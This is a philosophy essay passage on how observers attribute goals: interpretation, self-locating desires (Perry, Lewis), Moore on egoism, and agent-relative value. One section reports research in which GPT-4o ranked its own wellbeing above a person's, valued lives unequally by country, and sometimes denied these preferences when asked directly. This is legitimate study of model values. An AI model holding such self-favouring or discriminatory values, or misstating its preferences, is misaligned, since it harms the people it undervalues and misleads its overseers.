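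Dennett and Lewis disagree about whether two interpretations of a person can work equally well. Dennett accepts that they can, and that both patterns are then really there. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy where nothing fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But if someone proved that two different interpretations satisfied every principle of interpretation perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had overlooked a principle.

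### Organisms, and whether the assumption costs objectivity

The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh argues that we can't understand living things unless we recognise that they have goals and pursue them flexibly. In *Agency, goals, and perspective*, Cory Travers Lewis reports a talk in which Walsh described norms as objective facts about the relation between an organism and its surroundings. For example, chocolate is bad for dogs. This wasn't a fact before there were dogs, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

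The example shows that things can be objectively good or bad *for* an organism, but not what the organism's goals are. A dog that finds a bar of chocolate will usually eat it, even though chocolate is toxic to dogs. If we say that the dog's real goal is to stay healthy, we are treating its behaviour as a mistake, which requires the same kind of assumption as before. Flexible behaviour is better evidence of a goal, and Dennett's observer relies on it too.

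The article's comparison with maps is more useful for deciding whether such assumptions make a description less objective. Whether we use a cycling map, which shows hills, or a subway map, which doesn't, depends on our interests, but a cycling map that leaves out a hill is wrong. Similarly, a description that assumes the machine chooses what it ranks highest is conditional but no less objective, because anyone can check whether, on that assumption, the machine ranks paperclips above hooks.

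Descriptions of an agent's goal are less objective when observers make different assumptions about the agent's rationality and don't state them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. One observer thinks the man misjudges the odds and wants to be rich, while another thinks he knows the odds and enjoys hoping. If they report only the goal, each report depends partly on what that observer counts as a mistake.

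### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what language models value by asking them to choose between outcomes. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a procedure to pick the most informative ones.

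They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, to each description. Since models don't always give the same answer, the utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

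The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices better as the models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. Simple readouts of the models' internal activity predicted the utilities too, so this evidence doesn't come only from the answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

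The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in each country and fitted a utility curve for each, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, then about ten lives in one are worth as much as one life in the other, since ln 10 is about 2.3. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

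Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The answers do follow an ordering, but the fit assumes a planner that makes the model name the outcome it values more. If we reverse the sign of every μ and assume that the model names the outcome it values *less*, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. Nobody believes this second interpretation of GPT-4o, but neither the accuracy of the fit nor the lack of cycles is evidence against it.

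The habit reading is harder to dismiss. A model may give orderly answers because it learned from text in which people's answers are orderly, without being disposed to bring about any of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping training data explains why larger models have more similar utilities. The painting test helps a little, but it too relies only on what the model says it would do.

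*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes that concern religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. The paper then uses the rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. The accurate predictions support the rankings as descriptions of the models' answers, but the gap makes it harder to call them goals.

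An ordering can also be free of cycles and still make no sense, for example if it ranks saving ten people above saving twenty. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a stricter test that could catch this. The test takes an outcome, identifies the property that makes it worth choosing, and adds weaker and stronger versions to form a ladder of seven steps. A model with coherent values should prefer the higher of any two steps. To check that the higher steps were improvements, a second model judged every pair of steps on 146 ladders in both orders, making 6,132 comparisons.

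A language model can also be the observer, as when a program uses one to estimate what a person would pay for something. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that $7 would compensate them for swapping the mug for the pen. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' estimates. A program that fits one anyway will attribute preferences to the person that the model's own estimates contradict.

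## Two gods, a shopper and goals that contain "I"

An observer who reports that Ruth wants Ruth's collection to grow may leave out that her goal is self-locating, or *de se*. Ruth would say "I want *my* collection to grow", but her brother would not. Two 1979 papers, both of which start with beliefs, helped convince many philosophers that an impersonal description can't capture attitudes like this.

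### The shopper

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went around the counter. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Then he came to believe, in his own words, "I am making a mess". We can't explain why he stopped by saying that he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess, unless we add that he believed he was John Perry, and that belief also contains "I". If he had believed that he was de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained why he stopped equally well.

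Descriptions don't help either. He might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have to believe that he *was* that philosopher. He could also be right that he was making a mess even if the description was wrong because he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead. Pointing isn't enough either, because if he saw himself in a mirror without recognising himself, he could point and truly say "he is making a mess", and then push his cart faster to catch the man he saw.

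Perry thinks such cases refute the traditional view that believing something is just being related to a proposition that is true or false for everyone. He proposes distinguishing what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect them to check their carts, although each has a belief about a different person. A bystander can believe the same thing about Perry as he does, but not by being in that state, because in that state she would have a belief about herself.

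### The two gods

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so the gods know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

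If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, because he already knew them all. Lewis concludes that some knowledge isn't knowledge of propositions. It consists in correctly ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

Lewis grants that the manna-throwing god already knows the proposition he expresses when he says "I am on the tallest mountain". But if the thunderbolt-throwing god said the same words, they would express a different, false proposition, so a god who doesn't know which god he is can't tell which proposition his own words express.

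Lewis then makes the same argument about desire. Suppose the gods look over their world, find it very good, and want to live in exactly that world. They have a preference about every proposition, but neither cares much which god he is. If one of them started wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different.

### "Anna wants Anna to be fed"

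Suppose Anna has lost her memory and doesn't know her own name. She reads on the whiteboard in her hospital ward that a patient called Anna hasn't eaten since yesterday. She feels sorry for this patient and gives the nurse her own sandwich for the patient. The nurse recognizes Anna and hands it back.

"Anna wants Anna to be fed" is true here, but it would also be true if Anna knew her name, felt hungry and ate the sandwich. We can't tell from the sentence which of these two goals she has, even though one leads her to eat the sandwich and the other leads her not to. The kind wish is agent-neutral, like the wish of Ruth's brother. It is about Anna herself, but she doesn't know that.

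English has ways of reporting the difference from outside. "Anna wants to be fed" normally means that she thinks of the person she wants fed as herself, and "Anna wants that she herself be fed" makes this explicit. Philosophers disagree about whether sentences like the first always carry this meaning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical* discusses a drunk candidate who sees himself on television, doesn't recognise himself, and predicts that the man on the screen will win. *The Inessential Indexical* holds that we could truly say that he expects to win, but the reviewer thinks this would be false.

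### Goals over centred worlds

A mathematical description can avoid the ambiguity. A *centred world* is a possible world together with an individual in it and a time, written (w, i, t). Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who wondered what a cat wants when it is trying to get onto a roof to escape a dog. Some possible world contains two cats just like this one, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. The cat seems both to want that world and to fear it. We can resolve this by marking one of the two cats as the centre. The cat wants the world centred on the cat on the roof and fears the same world centred on the cat in the dog's jaws.

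We can now write Anna's two goals as different utility functions:

- The hungry Anna: U(w, i, t) = 1 if i eats soon after t in w, and 0 otherwise.
- The kind Anna: U(w, i, t) = 1 if Anna eats soon after t in w, and 0 otherwise.

The two functions give the same score whenever Anna is at the centre. They differ when somebody else is at the centre, which is what the kind Anna believes. Centred worlds also let us separate Ruth from her brother. With uncentred worlds, both of them ranked outcomes by the number of stamps Ruth owns. With centred worlds, Ruth's function counts the stamps that i owns, and her brother's counts the stamps that Ruth owns, whoever i is.

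Walter and the paperclip maximizer don't need i or t, because changing either one leaves their scores the same. Any goal about worlds can be written over centred worlds in this way, but a self-locating goal can't be turned into a ranking of worlds without losing its dependence on i or t.

The time matters for the same reason as the individual. At noon, Anna wants to eat soon after noon, and at six she wants to eat soon after six. If we described her goal using uncentred worlds, it would change all day. Over centred worlds, she has one function, and only the time at the centre changes. Fred's change of taste, by contrast, required a new function. Lewis gives the example of looking forward to the end of graduate admissions. When it comes, he is glad that the work is over. Knowing beforehand that it would end on that date gave him no relief.

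According to Lewis, the only change decision theory needs is for agents to assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. He illustrates this with Perry's Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out from books that there are two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and one in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. He is one of them but doesn't know which. If both go down, the Stanford man gets out and the Widener man doesn't, so the same world contains a good outcome and a bad one. A function that scores only whole worlds can't distinguish these outcomes. With centred worlds, if getting out is worth 1, staying lost is worth 0 and Lingens is 70% confident that he is at Stanford, going down has an expected value of 0.7 and going up has an expected value of 0.3.

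An outside observer can write down all of this. The letter i in Anna's function is a variable, like the "her" in "every collector wants her own collection to grow". The observer can then add that the centre is Anna at noon on Tuesday.

### Two copies and one meal

Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of Anna, memories included. The two women wake up hungry in adjacent beds, with one meal between them. Either woman could eat it, or they could send it to Clara, a patient next door. The table shows how each woman scores these three outcomes, depending on which goal they share. We assume the world contains 40 paperclips no matter who eats.

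| Shared goal | Whose score | Left woman eats | Right woman eats | Clara eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That I eat | Left woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| That I eat | Right woman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| That Clara eats | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| That there be more paperclips | Either | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If both women want Clara to eat, they will carry the tray next door together. If both want more paperclips, they have nothing to argue about, since the meal makes no difference to that goal. But if each wants to eat the meal herself, they compete, even though their minds could be identical and they have the same function, differing only in which woman is at the centre.

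The competition also disappears if the goal names one of the two women. If both want the *original* Anna to eat, and a wristband shows that the original is the woman on the left, the woman on the right will pass her the meal. Copies with self-locating goals don't have to fight. They may toss a coin, or each may also care about the other. Ruth and a rival collector compete for the same reason as the copies, but rival collectors usually differ in many other ways. A difference in character can't explain the conflict between the copies.

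Now suppose the room is dark and neither woman knows which bed she is in. Each thinks she is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so "the left woman eats" and "the right woman eats" both have an expected value of 0.5, and she has no preference between them. But if she finds the meal by touch, she prefers eating it to leaving it, because "I eat" scores 1 whichever woman she is. So she can act on her self-locating goal without knowing which woman she is.

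### Is "I" a special case?

Some philosophers think this is an ordinary puzzle that has been given too much importance. Cappelen and Dever (2013), in *The Inessential Indexical*, argue that Perry's example shows only that we can't always swap two names for the same thing when we explain an action. They imagine a shopper who is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and who keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His change of belief explains his change of behaviour just as Perry's did, but without involving "I". Morgan (2023) explains the sceptics' reasoning with an analogy. The mammals native to Wyoming or France have important things in common, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals do.

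The objection works against the sandwich example. A nurse who doesn't realise that the patient in bed 12 is her brother might want that patient to eat. "She wants her brother to be fed" would then be ambiguous in much the same way. So Anna's failure to recognise herself doesn't show that self-locating goals are special.

Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, accepts the point about Superman but argues that another of Perry's examples is different. A bear is chasing Al while Betty watches. Both know this, both want the bear to leave, and both know who everyone is. They also agree that the bear will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. Al is motivated to roll up, but Betty isn't. Ninan's argument runs roughly as follows:

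1. Suppose beliefs and desires are relations to propositions that are true or false for everyone and that anyone can believe or desire.
2. Then Betty can have the same belief as Al about what will make the bear leave, and the same desire that it leave.
3. We predict Al's behaviour from a general rule that anyone with this belief and this desire will be motivated to roll up in a ball, other things being equal.
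4. The rule predicts that Betty will be motivated to roll up too, which is false.

Everyone in this case knows who everyone is, so we can't treat it like the Superman case. One solution is to say that Al believes "if *I* roll up, the bear will leave", which Betty doesn't believe. Similarly, even if the two copies switch on the light and see exactly who is who, they still reach for the same meal.

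Stokke distinguishes two easily confused claims: that we need self-locating thoughts to act intentionally, and that these thoughts require a new theory of belief and desire. Ninan's argument supports the second claim. Magidor attacks that claim in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), mainly targeting Lewis's move from possible worlds to centred worlds. Cappelen and Dever's best-known examples are about action.

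*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) describes a man called François who is about to be shot. He believes that François is in danger, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table. François ducks. Cappelen and Dever think this explanation is complete, even though it doesn't include the belief "I am François". They suggest, as one way this could work, that every agent has an inventory of actions he can perform, and that an intention leads to action when it matches something in the inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory and nobody else's, so only he ducks, and he doesn't have to think about why. In another version, a helpful god moves people's bodies to suit their beliefs and desires. She sends François under the table, and he doesn't need to believe that he is François. These are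 models of how action could work, which is all Cappelen and Dever need to refute a claim about what action requires.

One could also use the inventory to reply to Ninan. Betty can't perform the action of Al's rolling up, so it isn't surprising that the belief and desire she shares with Al don't move her. But the rule for predicting behaviour then has to mention whose body can do what, as well as what people believe and want.

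The review of their 2013 book objects that the account leaves out deliberation. When Margo decides to play tennis, she intends that *she* play, not merely that some playing occur. It would be strange for anyone else to intend to perform Saul Kripke's action of releasing his unpublished papers, though they might intend to get him to release them. If the objection is right, we need first-person thought to make choices, even if we can operate a fax machine without it. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant.

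The copies make it harder to do without the centre. A sceptic could say that they have different goals about particular people, since the woman on the left wants the left woman to eat and the woman on the right wants the right woman to eat. But when the women first wake up, nothing in their heads distinguishes them, so the difference between their goals must come from where they are. This is possible, since people on Earth and Twin Earth may mean different things by "water" for a similar reason. Lewis objects that such goals no longer describe the state that produces behaviour. He discusses a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume and whose head may match Hume's in every relevant way. For psychology, Lewis wants to be able to say that both men believe the same thing and that only Hume is right. For the same reason, we would like to say that both copies reach for the tray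 because they want the same thing.

### Information or a role in action?

Lewis's observer describes the women using one function and two centres, while the sceptic's observer uses two functions and a record of which intentions move which arm. Neither description contains anything that only one of the women could know. The dispute about "I" therefore matters a great deal to the theory of belief and desire, but much less to whether an outsider can state a self-locating goal.

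When Anna learns that she is the patient on the whiteboard, it changes what she does with the sandwich, so self-locating knowledge is information for the person who gets it. The nurse already knew that Anna was that patient. The nurse can also know that Anna has just found out, since this is an ordinary fact about Anna. The same is true of the two gods. If the god on the tallest mountain discovered where he was, the other god, who knows every true proposition, would know that the god on the tallest mountain had located himself. He could then notice that he himself hadn't, and work out that he must be on the coldest mountain.

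Anna's goal doesn't play its usual part in the nurse's behaviour. Anna's wish to eat makes Anna reach for the sandwich. If the nurse were in the same state, she would want to eat it herself. Writing down Anna's function doesn't put the nurse in that state, just as believing that Perry is making a mess doesn't make a bystander check her own cart. The example of the helpful god suggests that something other than an "I" in the agent's thoughts could link a goal to the agent's behaviour. But the god still has to know which body each desire belongs to in order to decide which of the two copies to move, and she can find that out from outside.

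The observer's description therefore lacks a role in producing action, not a fact about the agent. Lewis compares impersonal knowledge to a portable map with no dot to show where the map is. The map isn't misleading, as one that left out the railways would be, but someone who wants to use it needs to know where they are. The nurse is in the same position. Her notes may say that the patient in bed 12 wants to eat at noon, but she won't bring the meal until she realises that it is noon now and that this is bed 12. She then learns where she is and what time it is, but nothing new about Anna's goal, which was already in the notes.

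## The egoist's own good

Each copy of Anna wants to eat the only meal, and an observer can describe both goals without contradiction. An ethical egoist also claims that each woman *ought* to pursue her own happiness as her one ultimate end. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that this doctrine is self-contradictory, because nothing can be good for one person only. If he was right, an outsider could report that Ruth wants her collection to grow, but could not truly say that its growth was good relative to Ruth but not to her rival.

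Moore's target was Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought that we should aim at everyone's happiness but that egoism was rational too. Sidgwick argued that an egoist who calls her own pleasure good without qualification must also count other people's pleasure, because one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". But she may claim only that her pleasure is good *for her*. Hurka (2003) reports in *Moore in the Middle* that Sidgwick thought nobody could then argue her out of her position.

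### Who owns the goodness?

Moore (1903), in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, tries to show that adding "for her" achieves nothing. With Ruth as the egoist, his argument runs as follows:

1. Ruth's happiness belongs to Ruth, but its goodness doesn't. When she calls it "my own good", she can only mean that something she has is good, or that her having it is good.
2. Either way, it is good absolutely, with no "for Ruth" attached.
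3. If it is good absolutely that Ruth should be happy, everyone else has as much reason to aim at her happiness as she has.
4. So if her happiness ought to be her sole ultimate end, it must be the only good thing there is.
5. Egoism makes the same claim for everybody. Ruth's happiness is therefore the only good thing, and so is Walter's, which Moore calls "an absolute contradiction".

The first step is right that nobody owns the goodness of Ruth's lunch. But "good for Ruth" needn't mean that she owns the goodness, just as "on the left for northbound drivers" doesn't mean that those drivers own the left. The second step assumes that all goodness is unqualified, which Sidgwick's egoist denies. By the fourth step, Moore has turned the egoist into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* calls an egotist, someone who thinks that all agents should aim at *his*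 well-being.

Moore knew that the egoist would insist on the qualification "for him," and in the next section of the chapter he lists four things that "good for him" could mean. The egoist's happiness might belong exclusively to him. It might be the only thing he ought to aim at, because that is how he will do the most good overall. He might merely desire it or think it good. Or it might be peculiarly appropriate for him to aim at it. According to Moore, none of these would make something a rational end for one person unless it were also good absolutely.

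Moore is least convincing when he says that calling a relation between two things fitting can only mean that the existence of that relation is absolutely good. Fear is a fitting response to a charging bear, but a hiker's fear doesn't make the world better. If a response can be fitting for one person without being absolutely good, the egoist can escape Moore's argument.

Hurka traces the disagreement to the question of whether goodness can be analysed. Moore thought it was a simple property, like squareness. A table is either square or not, even if it looks square from only one end of a room. Sidgwick defined the good as what one ought to desire, and it makes sense to say that different people ought to desire different things. W. D. Ross, who mostly shared Moore's view, later accepted a second sense of "good", meaning what it is right to feel satisfaction in. He thought other people's pleasure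 is good in that sense but one's own isn't.

This explains why Moore found relative goodness absurd, but unanalysability alone doesn't rule it out. "Earlier than" may be impossible to define, but it is still a relation between two events. To rule out relative goodness, Moore also needs goodness to be something a thing has on its own. Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, finds this assumption in a principle Moore stated more clearly in later work, that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature. If so, the value of Ruth's being happy can't depend on how that state relates to Ruth, Walter or anyone else. But an egoist has no reason to grant the principle, and Hurka also thinks it was a mistake, for reasons unrelated to egoism.

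### Broad's egoist

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, C. D. Broad found another way to make egoism consistent, which doesn't require relative goodness. His egoist can admit that other people's good experiences are as good as her own. She only denies that she has a duty to produce them. On this view, Ruth ought to produce good experiences in herself, and Walter ought to produce them in himself.

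Egoism is self-consistent, though it contradicts Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being must aim at good generally. According to Broad, Moore assumed, like Sidgwick, that there is one state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim. An egoist thinks there are as many ultimate ends as there are agents. Broad adds that if Moore's argument worked, a similar one would refute the extreme altruist, who thinks that each person should aim only at the good of everyone else. The altruist also gives each person a different end, although any two of these ends overlap a great deal.

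Sidgwick's egoist says that different things are good relative to different people, while Broad's says that people have different duties towards things that are equally good. Anyone who thinks that the right act always produces the most good must reject Broad's version. Suppose Ruth can either gain 10 units of well-being while Walter loses 8, or gain 9 while he loses 1. The second option does more good overall, a net gain of 8 rather than 2, but Broad's egoism requires her to choose the first.

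Broad thought that common sense would reject egoism "out of hand as grossly immoral", but he didn't think common sense was impartial either. We believe that we owe more to our parents, children and benefactors than to strangers, just because of how they are related to us. Broad called this *self-referential altruism*. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver (2022) judges most of the arguments made against egoism soon after Sidgwick to be poor. He takes more seriously the objection that some facts other than my own interest can justify what I do. That is an objection to the truth of egoism, and it would be unnecessary if egoism were contradictory.

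### Two predicates

Many modern philosophers follow Sidgwick and put the relativity into goodness itself. Moore took the egoist to be saying that, for every person x, x's happiness is the only good thing. On the relative reading, she says that x's happiness is the only thing that is *good relative to x*. If we fill in the names, we get:

- Ruth's happiness is good relative to Ruth and not good relative to Walter.
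- Walter's happiness is good relative to Walter and not good relative to Ruth.

Egoism is consistent on this reading. A contradiction would require the same predicate to be both true and false of something, but "good relative to Ruth" and "good relative to Walter" are different predicates, just as "within three miles of Carfax" and "within three miles of Lima" are.

Amartya Sen developed the idea, which he called *evaluator relativity*, in two papers of 1982 and 1983. He treats moral valuations as positional, like judgements about left and right. One of his examples is Othello's killing of his wife, Desdemona. Sen asks why that state of affairs should have the same value from Othello's position as from that of someone who had no part in it.

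Smith (2003), in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore*, connects relative value with Moore's argument. In passages that Schroeder (2007) quotes in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, Smith says that there would be nothing absurd about goodness being a relation, which would just mean that happiness is a relative value. He also claims that "good" in a person's judgment means good relative to that person. The egoist needs only the first claim, that goodness could be a relation, because she can always name the person something is good relative to.

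But consistency is easy to achieve. The same device would make "Ruth's hat is the only hat, and so is Walter's" consistent, if we were willing to talk about being a hat relative to someone. We still need a reason to think that "good relative to Ruth" stands for anything.

### Two jobs

Cullity looks for one in the case of the parents. His first example, in which the two children compete for one job, has an easy answer. The parents are judging different things, because one is pleased about his daughter's success and the other is sorry about his son's failure. Cullity therefore changes the example so that the children apply for different but equally good jobs, and both get them.

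Each parent can see that two good things have happened. Still, it makes sense for the daughter's father to celebrate her news more than the boy's, and for the boy's parent to do the opposite. Neither is mistaken in ranking the two events differently. Cullity concludes that the daughter's success is more valuable relative to her father.

He explains this with a relation of fittingness that can hold between an object, a response and the person who responds. "Good relative to me" means that it is fitting for me to favour the thing. A plate of oysters, for example, may be desirable for you and not for me, if you'll enjoy it and I won't. Not every evaluative word obviously works like this. Whether Nelson Mandela's achievement is praiseworthy doesn't depend on who might praise it.

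The example makes relative value look natural, but it doesn't rule out an approach like Broad's. One could say that the two jobs are equally good news and that the father has a special reason to celebrate one. Defenders of relative value need a case that it can explain and unqualified goodness can't, and many think the ethics of killing provides one.

### One killing or five

Suppose five people are each about to kill someone, and Franz can prevent all five killings only by killing an innocent man himself. Many people think it would be wrong for him to do so. Philosophers call a prohibition like this a *constraint*. Constraints are a problem for consequentialism, the view that the right act depends on how good the outcomes are. Five killings seem worse than one, so on this view Franz apparently ought to kill the man.

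A consequentialist could reply that killing someone to prevent five killings is more than five times as bad as an ordinary killing. Cullity, who discusses a similar case about torture, points out that other people ought then to prevent such a killing. If Franz decides to kill, a passer-by called Hans ought to stop him, even though five people will then die instead of one. But people who accept the constraint on Franz don't usually think Hans should intervene.

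With relative value, Franz and Hans have separate rankings. A killing by Franz is worse relative to Franz than five killings by other people. None of the killings is by Hans, so one is better than five relative to him. If each man ought to do what is best relative to him, Franz should refrain, and Hans shouldn't stop Franz if he goes ahead.

Douglas Portmore claimed that a theory of this kind keeps consequentialism's most attractive idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that Portmore's claim is false if "good" and "best" are indexicals that refer to the speaker's ranking. His example has two murders instead of five killings, but the argument is the same. We assume that both men accept the constraint and ask what each would mean by "Franz may bring about the best outcome".

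| Speaker | The "best" outcome | What the speaker has said | True, given the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franz | Five killings, none of them by Franz | Franz may refrain | Yes |
| Hans | One killing, by Franz | Franz may kill | No |

If Hans says that *anyone* may always bring about the best outcome, his claim is false because it also covers Franz. Franz can't truly say it either. Suppose Hans can prevent five killings by strangers only by killing. The best outcome relative to Franz is the one where Hans kills, but Franz agrees that Hans may not kill. No other speaker can truly make the claim either, so anyone who accepts both constraints and the indexical has to give up Portmore's attractive idea.

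The mistake is easy to make because every speaker can truly say "I may always bring about the best outcome". Every speaker can also truly say "I am here now", but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now.

In the 2007 paper, Schroeder adds that an indexical "good" would make some very odd remarks acceptable. Franz could say, "Hans speaks truly when he says that his murders are worse than mine, but his murders aren't worse than mine." A remark of this form is fine when it is about where people are. If Hans says "I am in Boston", Franz can agree that Hans has spoken truly and add that he himself isn't in Boston. But Franz's remark about the murders sounds like a contradiction.

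A defender could take "best" to mean best relative to the person whose action is under discussion, rather than relative to the speaker. Everyone may then bring about what is best relative to him or her, so Franz may refrain no matter who is speaking. Schroeder replies that if "best" worked this way, "Everyone may do what is best" should be ambiguous. "Everyone may do what is best for her" is ambiguous because "her" can refer either to each person or to a particular woman across the room, but nobody hears a second reading when "for her" is removed.

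He also thinks this reply changes the subject. Consequentialists have always taken their idea to imply that there is *one* ranking of outcomes, and that everyone may bring about the outcome ranked highest. An atheist who uses "God" as a name for Schroeder's wristwatch can say "God exists" without being a theist. Hurka objected in correspondence that this assumes the meaning in dispute. Schroeder answered that the inferences speakers find natural are evidence of what they mean, which seems fair, though it isn't proof.

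Cullity defends the relative principle without relying on what people have always meant. Suppose Franz knows that, all things considered, the outcome of refraining is preferable for him to the outcome of killing, where each outcome includes what he does. Then refraining is no less worthy of choice than killing, so it must be permissible. This argument can be stated without an indexical. Even so, Cullity says in *Value and Fittingness* that he finds the resulting form of consequentialism implausible, though he thinks we can make sense of relative value.

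As Schroeder recognises, the 2006 argument therefore counts against a claim about the ordinary word "good", but not against the rankings themselves. Hans can avoid the difficulty by saying that refraining is best *relative to Franz*. This specifies the ranking he means, and Franz can use the same words to say the same thing.

### "Orange relative to"

We still have to ask what Hans has said. Schroeder's other objection, in the 2007 paper, is that "good relative to" isn't ordinary English and that we may not understand it. He invents a rival theory on which everyone ought to bring about the most of what is *orange relative to* him or her. Its defenders can explain that phrase only as whatever relation makes the theory correct.

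Scientists introduced the term "electron" in much the same way, and nobody objects to that. But if "good relative to" is also just a name for whatever makes a theory work, the two theories differ only in the word they use. Nobody finds the orange theory compelling, so Schroeder suspects that the other one gets its appeal from the familiar word "good".

Several philosophers explain the phrase as "good from someone's point of view". Schroeder tries out three ways of understanding this:

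- "From Sen's point of view" might turn a sentence into one about what Sen could truly say. But then Schroeder could say that he published an article in a certain journal in 1982, from Sen's point of view, merely because Sen did.
- Truth in general might vary with points of view, as it varies with time. But then "Jim is taller than Andy" would also be the kind of sentence that could be true from one point of view and false from another.
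- The phrase might work like "Franz believes that". But the situation is symmetrical, so Franz's killings aren't really worse than other people's. Franz would have to be wrong about what is better for the constraint to apply to him.

Cullity agrees that no ordinary phrase has the right meaning, but he thinks English already contains the relation in words such as "desirable" and "praiseworthy", which mean that an object is worthy of a certain response. This is a good answer to the comparison with orange, because whether a thing is orange has no such connection with how it is fitting to respond to it.

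Schroeder raises a problem for definitions of this kind. Suppose one outcome is better than another, without qualification, if it is fitting for *everyone* to prefer it. If one killing is better than five, then it is fitting for everyone, including Franz, to prefer that Franz kill, so killing is better relative to Franz. But the account of constraints required killing to be worse relative to Franz.

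Cullity's solution, which he credits to Jussi Suikkanen, is to define unqualified goodness by what it is fitting for an *impartial spectator* to favour. The spectator prefers one killing to five, while Franz fittingly prefers not to kill, and both can be fitting without conflict. Cullity also uses the spectator to improve on Smith, who counts a good as neutral if we can say what makes it good without mentioning the person it is good relative to. That is close to the test for an agent-neutral goal. But if two equally deserving runners each fittingly want to win, a tie might be best impartially even though it isn't best relative to either runner. Smith's account can't allow this, because it makes neutral goodness one kind of goodness relative to a person.

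Cullity specifies that the spectator must be *fittingly* impartial, which rules out a spectator who is impartial only because they care about nothing. This won't explain relative goodness to a reader who doesn't already understand "fitting", but demanding an explanation without any evaluative words may be too strict, since Moore couldn't have given one for "good" either.

### Good for Walter and good relative to Walter

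In *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, Fritzson (2016) accepts the phrase "from the person's point of view" and proposes that the person's attitudes for and against things determine that point of view. On a simple version of this proposal, new stamps are good relative to Walter because he favours them. An observer who knows what Walter favours can say so without being interested in stamps. The proposal also suggests an answer to the last of Schroeder's three readings. If Franz is more strongly against killing than against letting other people kill, his attitude needn't involve any mistaken belief about which killings are worse.

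However, this account makes relative value depend on attitudes that a person might lack. Suppose Franz didn't mind killing people and cared only about keeping the total number of killings down. Killing one man would then be best relative to Franz, and the constraint would no longer apply to him. Most people who believe in the constraint think it applies to callous people too. Cullity's account allows for this, because a man who doesn't mind killing may be failing to respond as he should. Attitudes are a better guide if we only want to describe what Franz is trying to achieve.

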